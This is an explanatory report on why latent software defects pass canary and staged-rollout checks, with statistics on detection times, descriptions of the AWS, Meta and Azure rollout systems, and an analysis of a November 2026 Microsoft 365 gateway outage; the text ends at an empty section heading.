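# Latent software defects that pass canary and staged rollout checks

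## Staged release and the defects it can miss

In a staged rollout, engineers release a new version of software to a few machines or users, watch for signs of harm, and extend it to the rest if they see none. The first group is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried underground as an early warning of gas. If they see signs of harm in this group, the engineers restore the old version on those machines (a rollback), and most users never notice.

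Amazon, Google and Meta all release software in stages. This method is good at finding faults that do damage at once, but much worse at finding latent defects, which are accidental faults in running software that have not yet caused a visible failure. A latent defect can pass every stage of a rollout and remain on every machine a company owns until some condition, called the trigger, turns it into a failure. The trigger may be a date, an unusual request, or a machine's fiftieth day without a restart. Latent defects caused the failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991 and a worldwide Google Cloud outage in 2025.

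### From merge to full deployment

In 2020, Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, described the path of a single change in unusual detail. AWS (2021) submitted her account to NIST, the American standards institute. Before a programmer can merge a change, that is, add it to the shared copy of the code, a colleague has to read and approve it. After that, a pipeline, which is a chain of automated steps, handles the change, and no engineer needs to look at it again. Liguori writes that she usually forgets about the change at this point and goes on to her next task.

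The pipeline compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of it against simulated versions of other services. It then installs the new version in several test environments. The last of these resembles production (the system that customers use) as closely as the team can manage, including its alarms. Integration tests call the service there as a customer would, with valid and invalid inputs. Some teams add a fuzz test, which generates a large number of possible inputs, or a short test under heavy load. These two tests are the most likely to find faults that appear only with unusual inputs or heavy traffic, but not every pipeline includes them.

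In production, AWS first deploys a new version to what it calls one box, such as a single virtual machine, which serves at most 10% of the requests in its region. The pipeline monitors this canary for at least an hour. If no alarm goes off, the new version replaces the old one on the region's other machines, typically no more than a third of them at a time, and the pipeline then monitors the region for at least 12 hours before continuing. Engineers call such a waiting period bake time. AWS starts with a quiet region, so that a bad change hurts few customers, and then moves to a busy one, where customers are likely to use all of the new code. Groups of regions follow, three at once and then up to twelve in AWS's example, with two to four hours of bake time after each group. When Liguori wrote, a typical change reached all 24 AWS regions in four or five business days.

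An automatic check on the canary needs something to compare it with. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the craft of keeping large services running), uses a control group of machines still on the old version. Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives and the canary takes 5% of the traffic. The error rate across the whole service is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, which an engineer could easily attribute to something else. Measured separately, the canary shows 20% errors and the control group almost none. The chapter warns against the simpler method of comparing the same machines before and after a change, because people use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday, whatever software it runs.

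*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a broadly similar system that every code and configuration change at the company has to pass. It compares the changed machines with a matched group of unchanged ones, and it gives every service default checks on processor use, memory use, crashes and error rates. Most teams never change the defaults. Teams that write their own checks have to avoid making them too sensitive, because engineers soon learn to ignore false alarms. Over one year Meta cut the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%.

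When a check fails, the AWS pipeline automatically restores the previous version, and the rollback has often started before the on-call engineer begins work on the problem. A team can also use a feature flag, which turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. AWS's current guidance points out that this lets the team disable a troublesome feature and keep the rest of the new version. But flags weaken the evidence that a rollout provides, because a version can go through every stage with its new feature switched off, and the rollout then doesn't test that feature. AWS has a staged pipeline for flag changes too, though its guidance lets a team switch a feature on everywhere at once.

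### Why companies release this way

All this delays a release by days, and companies accept the delay because their own changes are what most often breaks their services. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts the company's outages from 2010 to 2017 by trigger, based on a sample of thousands of postmortems (the reports that engineers write after an incident). New program versions triggered 37% of the outages, and new configuration triggered another 31%. In 2023 the messaging company Slack found that its own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents its customers noticed. According to Slack's *Deploy Safety*, the company then aimed to catch a bad release before it reached 10% of its machines. By January 2025 the hours of customer disruption caused by changes had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, and the sharpest improvement came after Slack introduced automatic rollback.

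Such figures are a good reason to watch a change closely while it is going out, but not to relax once it is out. The other 32% of the outages in Google's count began without any push of new code or configuration, for instance because users changed their behaviour (9%) or performance decayed (5%). Even when a push does set off an outage, it may only have exposed a much older fault.

### Fault, failure and trigger

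Describing that last possibility requires more precise terms than "bug". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that the field still uses. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For example, a wrong line of code is a fault, the wrong number it leaves in memory is an error, and the wrong bill that reaches a customer is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure. The paper calls a fault dormant if it has not caused an error and active if it has.

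A latent defect can be dormant or active. Code that mishandles 29 February is dormant on every other day and leaves no trace in the running machine. A memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and fails to return it, is active from the first minute. Users see no failure until the memory runs out, but an engineer who plotted memory use over the first few days of the rollout could see it rising.

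The trigger of a failure is distinct from the underlying fault. In O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a sample report from Google's book on site reliability, a search service collapses under a surge of traffic caused by public interest in a new sonnet. The surge is the trigger, while the faults are a latent bug and a resource leak. An engineer who only adds machines until the traffic subsides leaves both faults in place for the next surge.

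Triggers come in at least five kinds.

| Trigger | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A date | A program finds "the same day next year" by adding one to the year, and on 29 February it produces a date that does not exist. |
| A rare input | A customer combines two settings that no customer has combined before, and the program crashes. |
| Accumulated running time | A 32-bit counter of milliseconds runs out of room after 49.7 days and starts again from zero. |
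| Accumulated numeric error | A program rounds a running total down at every update, and after enough updates the total is plainly wrong. |
| An unusual combination of load and hardware | Two parts of a program collide over the same data, but only at peak traffic on a processor with many cores. |

### What the method assumes

Staged rollout relies on the assumption that a harmful change will show its harm early and on a small sample. For this to hold, the harm must appear within the bake time, the sample must resemble the rest of the system closely enough to trigger the fault, and the check must measure something that the harm affects.

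Most faults seem to surface soon after the change that introduced them. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, sorted 258 of Google's public incident reports by cause. Of the 53 incidents caused by code defects, 43 (81%) had surfaced soon after the change. This evidence is weak, because Bunschoten labelled only 50 of the reports by hand and used a language model for the rest, and the labels rely on hints in the wording, such as a mention of a recent change. The sample is also biased, because incident reports cover only defects that have already caused a failure. Defects that were still latent in 2025 are not counted, so the true share of defects that surface early must be lower than the share among reported incidents, by an unknown amount.

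Staged release can't be relied on to expose a defect early if the defect is triggered by a date. A thousand machines reach 29 February no sooner than one does, so a larger canary doesn't help. AWS avoids starting deployments at night, at weekends or on holidays so that engineers are available if something goes wrong. This is sensible, but it means a new version spends its first hours on ordinary working days.

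A canary can also miss defects that appear only after a program has been running for a long time. Installing a new version normally restarts the program, so every machine in the canary begins with zero running time. If engineers watch a thousand machines for an hour, they collect a thousand machine-hours of exposure (the amount of use a change has had so far), but no machine has run for longer than an hour. The defect in the table's millisecond counter takes seven weeks to appear, while AWS's entire rollout finishes within one week.

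Accumulated numeric error also grows slowly, and it often goes undetected. Most of the time, the answer is wrong by too little for anyone to notice, and the service returns it promptly, without a crash or an error code. Meta's default checks measure processor use, memory use, crashes and error rates, all of which would stay flat while the total drifted.

A canary can miss a defect triggered by rare inputs because its small sample of traffic may not include them. More traffic improves the odds, which is why AWS sends a change to a busy region second and lets its teams make the pipeline wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function. But 100 calls would probably miss a request that comes once in a million, and the number needed can be calculated from how rare the request is. If only one customer uses the combination of settings that triggers the defect, and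 the canary does not serve that customer, a longer bake time will not expose it.

Even a large canary can miss defects if its load or hardware differs from the rest of the fleet. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary released at a quiet hour, or in a low-traffic region like the one AWS deliberately deploys to first, probably won't expose them. A canary that runs on one server model gives no evidence about how the release behaves on another.

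Google says that the frequency of releases limits how long a team can watch each one. A team that releases every day cannot watch each release for a week unless it runs several canaries at once, which Google strongly advises against because their effects get mixed up. KL and colleagues recognise that some regressions are "slow burns", but other deployments are queuing behind the one under watch, so a decision has to be made within a time limit. Their slow burns become visible after hours of traffic, whereas a defect triggered by a counter may take weeks to appear, and one triggered by a leap day up to four years.

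A staged rollout protects the company only until it is complete. While the new version is on 5% of the machines, a failure can affect only a small part of the traffic, and engineers can compare those machines with the other 95%. Once every machine runs the new version, there is no control group left. If a date triggers a defect after that, it affects every machine at once, or every machine in a time zone, much as if the company had never staged the release.

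### The same defect in many places

The worst case so far is one company with the same fault on all its machines. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, edit and test code over many steps with limited human direction, raise the possibility of a problem that extends beyond one company.

Technology companies' own figures suggest that AI already writes much of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote on 22 April 2026 that AI now generated about 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn (quoted in Singh, *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, 2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 25% and adds that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of 2026. These figures cover only new code, which is a small part of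 the code running at any moment, and they can't be applied to other firms. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) says nobody has measured the share across the industry. The closest measure it reports is a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The 1,149 professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

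Suppose a thousand companies ask the same model for a date calculation and get code with the same leap-day mistake. Each company reviews and tests the change, then puts it through a canary. All thousand canaries pass, but this is very little evidence that the code is sound, because none of them included a 29 February. The mistake is a correlated defect, meaning the same or an equivalent fault in many programs that share an origin, such as a model, library or habit. It could make companies with no code, supplier or engineer in common fail on the same morning.

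Programmers have always shared libraries and copied one another's mistakes, so the same latent defect could pass canaries at many organizations even before coding agents existed. If agents come to write much of the world's code, one kind of defect could pass thousands of separate canaries. The scale of the problem depends on how often a model repeats a mistake for different customers, and on whether the repeated mistakes cause no visible failures while the rollout is being monitored.

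## What a canary check can detect, and how long it would need

Suppose one request in a million contains the combination of settings that makes a new version fail. The canary may not receive such a request while engineers are watching. Let p be the probability that any one request triggers the defect, and assume that requests are independent. The probability that none of n requests triggers the defect is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np).

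A canary that serves 100 requests a second handles 360,000 in an hour. If p is one in a million, np is 0.36 and the chance of triggering the defect at least once in that hour is about 30%. Raising that chance to 95% requires an np of about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. That takes three million requests, or about 8.3 hours.

Engineers can reverse the same arithmetic to interpret a clean canary. If n requests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean hour at 100 requests a second could still miss a defect that affects one request in 120,000. On a service that receives 10,000 requests a second in total, that defect would cause 7,200 failures a day. An AWS team that makes its pipeline wait for 100 calls to a function, and sees no failures, has ruled out only failure rates above 3%.

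Many failures this rare do little harm, because the user tries again and succeeds. Failures this rare matter when one request can crash a whole server or corrupt stored data, or when the failure rate later jumps because customers have changed what they do.

### When more traffic does not help

The formula depends on p staying the same across requests. This is a fair approximation for a defect triggered by a rare input, and more traffic then speeds up discovery. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, treat a staged rollout as a modern form of accelerated life testing. In their example, a first stage of 1,000 users exposes defects 20 times as fast as 50 in-house testers, and the full base of 10,000 users exposes them 200 times as fast. They call this proportionality a simplifying assumption.

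The assumption fails for a date trigger. Before the date, p is zero, so the defect cannot trigger however large n is. On the day itself, p may jump to 1. Detection therefore depends on whether the rollout includes the date. 29 February occurs once every 1,461 days, so a five-day rollout that starts on a random day has roughly a 1 in 290 chance of including it.

Butler and Finelli derived the formula for programs such as flight-control software in a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They warned in a footnote that a probability that changes over time makes the problem harder, because testers would have to put the system into the state it would have reached at each point of its mission and test it there.

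### Telling a defect from ordinary failures

So far the calculation has assumed that engineers recognise the failure when it happens. Large services always fail some requests for reasons that have nothing to do with the release, such as network timeouts. Call this ordinary failure rate b, and let d be the extra failure rate that the defect adds. In n requests, engineers should expect nb ordinary failures, and chance alone makes that count vary with a standard deviation of about √(nb). The defect adds nd failures. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, the extra failures reach it when nd = 3√(nb), which gives

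n = 9b/d²

If one request in 1,000 fails even without the defect, and the defect adds one failure per million requests, n comes to 9 billion requests. At 100 requests a second, that takes nearly three years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes engineers know b exactly. If they estimate b from a control group of the same size as the canary, chance affects both counts and the time doubles. Even then, the alarm would go off only about half the time, since the canary's count is as likely to fall below its average as above it.

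The table gives both waiting times for a canary that serves 100 requests a second.

| Requests that trigger the defect | Time for a 95% chance of one trigger | Time to stand out if 1 request in 1,000 fails anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 minutes | 10 days |
| 1 in a million | 8.3 hours | 2.9 years |

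Because d is squared, a defect ten times rarer takes a hundred times as long to stand out. A rollout can therefore trigger a defect repeatedly and still pass. In the AWS pipeline, the canary serves at most a tenth of its region's traffic. If the canary handles 100 requests a second, the region handles at least 1,000. At 1,000 a second, the region receives about 43 million requests in the 12 hours of bake time after the whole region has changed over. The one-in-a-million defect causes about 43 failures in that time. But the region also has about 43,200 ordinary failures, give or take 208, so nobody would notice another 43.

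The wait is much shorter if the failure looks like nothing the service has produced before. Then b is zero for that kind of failure, and a single crash with an unfamiliar error message can be enough evidence, so the canary needs 8.3 hours instead of three years. Sorting failures by kind helps even when that kind has occurred before. If ordinary failures of the same kind affect one request in a million, n drops from 9 billion to 9 million, which takes 25 hours.

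*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors rollouts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system, also called Gandalf, removes details that vary, such as machine names, from each error message and groups similar messages into "fault signatures". A generic code such as "error 500" can cover several faults, and counting them together would make a new one harder to detect. The method depends on programs reporting specific errors. Gandalf missed one real problem because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. It also doesn't count wrong answers that produce no error message.

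### Azure's two time windows

When Li and colleagues wrote, Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one in a day. Gandalf therefore has to detect a problem and also identify which change caused it.

It first uses the previous 30 days to forecast how often each fault signature should appear in an hour, then flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. The example service with its mixed failures has about 360 ordinary failures an hour, with a standard deviation of 19. Crossing a similar threshold there would take 76 extra failures in an hour, but the one-in-a-million defect adds about one every three hours.

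Once Gandalf has flagged a fault, it counts each occurrence as a vote against the changes that the same machine had recently received, and as a veto against blaming any change that arrived later. Votes count most if the fault appeared within an hour of the installation, less if it took a day or three days, and least after that. This weighting suits most faults, but it makes Gandalf slowest to link a latent defect to the change that caused it. A classifier trained on past cases then uses the number of machines, clusters and customers affected to decide whether to stop the rollout, so a single strange crash on one machine might not be enough to stop it.

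Gandalf checks rollouts on two timescales. A fast layer compares the hour before each installation with the hour after it and can reach a decision in about five minutes. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems on Azure appear within an hour of installation. A slower layer analyzes a 30-day window using more complex methods and takes about three hours to decide.

The slower layer found faults that an hour of monitoring would have missed. In one case, Gandalf detected the problem more than 32 hours after deployment, when faults had appeared on a few machines with no obvious spike. According to the paper, such latent faults are usually triggered by a particular user action, such as opening a certain directory. In another case, an update to a network agent crashed machines in the canary stage 24 to 72 hours after they received it. The update's script had skipped one hardware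 revision, which left old firmware running with a new driver.

A long window makes it harder to identify the update that caused a failure. One faulty update deleted a folder without causing any trouble at the time. A customer's operating-system update later failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to that second update. Even a long window can miss a defect. One in Microsoft 365 stayed latent for three months, longer than a 30-day window would cover.

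Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that host customers' virtual machines (the "data plane"). Its precision was 92.4%, so roughly one alarm in thirteen was false. The paper also reports 100% recall. Recall normally means the share of all bad rollouts that a system catches, but Azure had no complete list of them. Li and colleagues instead counted high-impact outages (severity classes 0 to 2) and found that bad rollouts had caused none. A defect that was still latent in November 2018 or did only minor damage could not lower this score.

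For the services customers use to create and manage their machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The paper gives 99.8%, which is the result if the two misses are counted against all 1,200 deployments, most of which had no problem.

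### Why engineers cannot simply lower the threshold

A lower threshold would catch rarer defects sooner but also raise more false alarms. Google advises teams to evaluate a canary on perhaps no more than a dozen metrics. A team that tests 12 metrics every five minutes for 12 hours makes 1,728 comparisons. If each comparison used fresh data and a threshold of three standard deviations, chance alone would cause about two false alarms per release.

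At Meta, the checks must also finish within what KL and colleagues call a time budget, because other changes are waiting behind the one being tested. A false alarm pauses or reverses a good release, which lengthens the queue and leaves more services half updated. Investigating false alarms wastes the on-call engineers' time, so they start to ignore a noisy check, and some ask to delete it. Azure's engineers were sceptical too. One team, going by past experience, told its release manager that the faults Gandalf had flagged were unrelated to its update, and the manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team looked more closely and found that the update was at fault.

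Error rates are noisier in small canaries because a few failures can change the rate a lot. Meta's Service Health Checker, which runs the company's checks, therefore lets a team skip a check on the smallest canaries and apply it only at later stages. This avoids judging a change on too little data, but the first machines to get the change run without that check.

Meta cut false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year through several measures. Improving the default checks did more overall than helping individual teams write better ones, because few teams change the defaults. Documentation, a chat channel and office hours brought more poor checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards did. Meta also runs a daily process that labels each check's verdicts as right or wrong from what happened next, such as whether engineers rolled a change back and then tried the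 same change again. Before a team alters a check, it can replay the new version on 30 days of past data and on known incidents. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. KL and colleagues give no matching figure for the bad changes that the checks let through, and they point out that a check can also produce fewer false alarms because it has become too loose to detect anything. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether Meta now catches more defects.

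A standard statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if an engineer runs it once, on a sample of a size fixed in advance. Netflix's developers ran such tests repeatedly as the data came in, hoping to catch a bad release early, and every extra look added another chance of a false alarm. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, replaced them with sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each look to keep the chance of a false alarm across all looks below a chosen limit, such as 1%. In one canary, the new test detected slower playback starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several devices. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

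The slowdown was small, but it showed across much of the range of start times, and the playback bug visibly cut the number of successful starts. Sequential tests find such widespread faults faster, but they don't reduce the amount of data needed to find a rare one. Netflix's test compares the whole distribution of start times in the canary with that in the control group, rather than just the averages. Even for a single look at the data with a 1% error limit, the paper's sample-size formula gives about 120,000 observations in each group to measure the difference to within one percentage point, and about 12 million to measure it to within a tenth of a point. Developers need the test to end, so they set a tolerance, which is a difference too small to matter, and the release passes once the test shows that any difference is smaller. A defect that affects one user in a million is below any tolerance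 a team could practically set.

### What a clean record can prove

Aircraft designers faced these limits long before cloud companies did. Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. A test of one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

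A company with a million machines could now collect ten billion machine-hours in about 14 months, so scale has removed part of the obstacle. But the company would first have to install the new version on every machine, and any failure it found would already be affecting customers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without one, if the observer knows nothing else about the software. On that assumption, a canary that has run cleanly for 12 hours has an even chance of lasting another 12, and about one chance in 60 of lasting another 30 days.

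This is too pessimistic for most releases, because engineers usually have other evidence, most obviously a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that too. If the last n products of a method were all sound, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next will be sound is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After fifty sound releases in a row, that is about 98%. The formula assumes that the next release is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A team also cannot be sure that its last fifty releases were sound, because the triggers for some latent defects may not have occurred yet.

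Longer testing improves reliability less and less. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew only about 3.6-fold. Frequent faults tend to cause failures first and engineers remove them, so the faults that remain are increasingly the rare ones. Staged rollouts also tend to expose frequent defects first and leave the rare ones undetected.

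Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems that Adams published in an IBM journal in 1984. About a third of the faults in those systems caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Adams concluded that a user gains most from fixing a small number of frequent defects early. For most defects found after long use, he thought the typical user would do better to wait until one caused trouble, partly because fixes introduce new faults.

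That advice was for a single user. A canary of 100 machines watched for 12 hours has about one chance in 36,500 of exposing a given fault of this kind. When the same software runs on a million machines, the fault causes an error on one of them about every two days.

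## Microsoft 365, November 2026: a defect that stayed silent for three months

When a rare fault stops one machine in a large fleet, the other machines normally take over its work and customers notice nothing. On 12 November 2026, such a takeover made a latent defect far more harmful. In less than two hours, most of the North American gateway servers for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite, stopped responding. Most users of Exchange Online, the suite's email service, could not reach their mailboxes. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, ranks the outage among the biggest in the suite's history.

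Only an unusual load could trigger the defect. It had been on the servers since the summer, when it passed a staged rollout that lasted several weeks.

### A fix that passed every stage

Gateway servers receive customers' connections and pass them on to the services behind them. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses, and the fix contained the defect. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna summarised the preliminary findings in a post on X, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). He said that the update went through the company's "safe deployment" process and that engineers saw no problems while it spread around the world. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without any impact, according to the post.

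In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) describes the fault as a latent Windows defect specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online. Standard Windows did not contain the defect, so the many other machines running Windows could not have exposed it before it harmed Exchange Online's customers.

Microsoft says that AI had no part in the outage. It called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" in an early post on X, as IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports, and again ruled out AI tools in its final report. This is a company's account of its own failure, and it covers the cause of the outage, not how a programmer wrote the July fix. Still, there is no reason here to blame a coding agent, and the case is evidence about staged release rather than about code that agents write.

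### Why more cores made the defect worse

A server's processor has many cores, which work on different connections at the same time. Sometimes two cores need to change the same data, such as a list of open connections. To keep them from corrupting it, the program uses a lock, which only one core can hold at a time, so any other core that needs it has to wait. Lock contention is the queue that builds up when many cores need the same lock. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which summarises the final report, places the contention in an internal Windows process that handles incoming connections.

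Suppose, using invented figures, that each connection takes 1 millisecond of a core's time and holds the lock for 0.02 milliseconds of it. One core can then handle 1,000 connections a second. But only one connection can hold the lock at a time, so the whole server can handle at most 1/0.00002, or 50,000, a second, no matter how many cores it has. A server with 16 cores never gets near that limit, because its cores are fully busy at 16,000 connections a second. A server with 64 cores would handle 64,000 without the lock, but the lock limits it to 50,000.

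Suppose also that a 64-core server receives 38,400 connections a second at a normal daily peak, which is 60% of what its cores can handle. If 14% of the servers are out of service, each remaining server receives 16% more traffic than usual (1/0.86). Suppose a second service, moved over from another gateway, adds a further 15%.

| Situation | Connections per second | Core capacity needed | Lock capacity needed |
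| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-core test server at its limit | 16,000 | 100% | 32% |
| 64-core server, normal peak | 38,400 | 60% | 77% |
| The same, with 14% of servers missing | 44,700 | 70% | 89% |
| The same, with the second service added | 44,200 | 69% | 88% |
| The same, with both | 51,300 | 80% | 103% |

The server keeps working under either condition alone. Together they overload the lock, even though the cores seem to have a fifth of their capacity to spare. The queue for the lock then grows by about 1,300 connections every second. Each waiting connection occupies memory, and in many programs a waiting core also wastes processor time by repeatedly checking the lock. Microsoft's servers ended up with both processor and memory exhausted.

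Below the limit, the defect adds very little delay. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait for a lock is ρ/(1 − ρ) times as long as a connection holds it, where ρ is the share of time the lock is in use. In the example, the average wait is 0.07 milliseconds at a normal peak and 0.17 milliseconds with 14% of the servers missing. A canary check that compared response times with those of a control group would be very unlikely to detect such a short delay.

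Extending the rollout to more servers did not expose the defect either, because each new server received roughly its normal share of traffic. The fix ran on a worldwide fleet for three months, but nearly always at loads the servers could handle. The chance of triggering this defect stays practically zero until a server's load crosses a threshold, after which almost every request is affected, whereas a rare-input defect has a fixed chance of being triggered by each request.

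Microsoft ran load tests, which push servers past normal conditions, but they did not catch the defect. In its preliminary report, quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026), Microsoft blamed the "traffic mix and SKUs used in our labs" (SKUs are hardware models). The labs had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. That was the wrong choice for a defect of this kind, although the weakest hardware usually fails first. Even at its limit, the example's 16-core server would use less than a third of the lock's capacity, so a tester could reasonably conclude that the fix was safe.

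The traffic mix matters because different kinds of work use different parts of a program. In the example, demand for the lock depends on the number of connections, not the amount of data they carry. Test traffic that sent a lot of data over a few connections could keep every core busy and still create little demand for the lock.

### How the failure spread

El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) give the main times from the final report.

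| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Customers begin to lose access |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers establish that the problem is unavailable servers and not a traffic spike |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on customers ends |
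| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft 365 has two independent gateway systems, built differently, so that many services can switch from one to the other when something breaks. Teams, the suite's chat and meeting service, switched at 01:07. According to IBTimes UK, a routing problem in the US East region had made Teams requests time out, and Teams automatically moved to the gateway that also handled Exchange Online. Microsoft regards such a failover as part of normal operations. This one added load to the shared gateway and changed its mix of traffic.

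Nothing failed for the next 15 hours. Teams moved in the evening, US Eastern time, so the gateway had not yet carried the new load during a North American working day. An engineer who watched the gateway for 12 hours after the failover, as long as AWS watches a region after a release, would have seen nothing wrong.

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. In Microsoft's preliminary account, posted on 16 November, Lamanna blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report is the better guide because Microsoft had longer to investigate. Microsoft had taken these servers out of service to install the latest version of the gateway's software, so the rollout of one version helped to trigger a defect that the rollout of an earlier version had let through. Taking that much capacity out of service was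 not reckless, since AWS replaces up to a third of a region's machines at a time.

The outage began at 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York and 8:20 a.m. in Seattle). As North American traffic peaked, some servers crossed the threshold and stopped responding. Traffic management, the software that decides which server each user reaches, then sent their users to servers that still worked. This redirection is common and normally hides a broken machine from customers, because most faults don't depend on how busy the neighbouring machines are. On 12 November, however, extra load was part of the trigger, so every redirected user brought another server closer to failure.

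If a share f of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its normal load. That is 1.16 times with 14% out, 2 times with half out, and 5 times with 80% out. People also reload pages that fail, and many programs retry automatically, so the true load could be higher.

A cascade of this kind can continue after its original cause is gone. In the invented example, each server can handle 50,000 connections a second and normally receives 38,400 at peak, so the fleet needs about 77% of its servers running to carry ordinary peak traffic. Once more than about 23% have failed, sending the second service back to its own gateway no longer stops the collapse, because ordinary peak traffic alone overloads the remaining servers.

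NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July* describes how Microsoft divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, organised by region, to keep a failure in one unit from spreading. Lamanna said this containment failed because of "a separate issue", but iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes that he did not describe it.

According to the final report, as servers in one capacity unit stopped responding, traffic management sent their requests to other units, and then to other regions once North America had no capacity left. Every unit that received the traffic ran software with the same defect. Separating units can keep a damaged server from directly harming servers in other units, but it gives little protection if the overload can move between them.

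According to Lamanna, the defect reached the whole fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. He gave no region for that figure, but the final report applies it to North America, so it is not a share of Microsoft's servers worldwide.

### Why recovery took almost a day

Engineers needed three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than a surge of traffic. The two are easy to confuse during a cascade because traffic to the remaining servers rises sharply in both cases. In a real surge, engineers would add servers or turn some users away, but in November they first had to find out why the existing servers had stopped.

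The response was also disorganised. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, according to internal memos that Reuters reviewed and IBTimes UK describes. In a memo dated 23 November, corporate vice-president Amanda Silver called the experience a "fog of war". Diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems, and she wrote that this made it hard to keep a shared record of what engineers suspected and had decided.

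The July change was probably harder to suspect because it had already run everywhere for three months, far longer than Gandalf's 30-day window. Engineers facing a sudden failure look first at recent changes, and the obvious candidates were the Teams failover and the new version on its way to the servers.

Lamanna said the defect's age kept engineers from quickly undoing the change with a rollback or feature flags once they had found it. By November, the version that a rollback would have restored also contained the defect. Going back to a version from before July would have removed every other fix made since then, and newer parts of the system might not have worked with it. Engineers instead had to write a new update that returned the connection-handling code to its earlier state.

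Engineers then had to install the update on servers that had stopped responding. They took each server out of service, restarted it from its failed state, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to the pool. Microsoft had automated recovery processes, but according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* it had not designed them for so broad a failure.

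Restarting servers without the update didn't help, because hours of backed-up traffic immediately overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. Even repaired servers can't safely be brought back a few at a time if they receive all the traffic. In the example, a 64-core server without the defect can handle 64,000 connections a second, so 60% of the fleet has to be running to carry an ordinary peak. This may explain why, as iTnews reports, engineers applied the update to very large blocks of servers, in some cases more than half a region. They brought the servers back gradually and watched whether they stayed stable.

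Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office apps recovered earlier because they could switch to the other gateway, which was still working, but Exchange Online could not. Some features in the other services depended on Exchange Online data, so calendars and availability indicators kept failing even after Teams was back.

### Effects on customers

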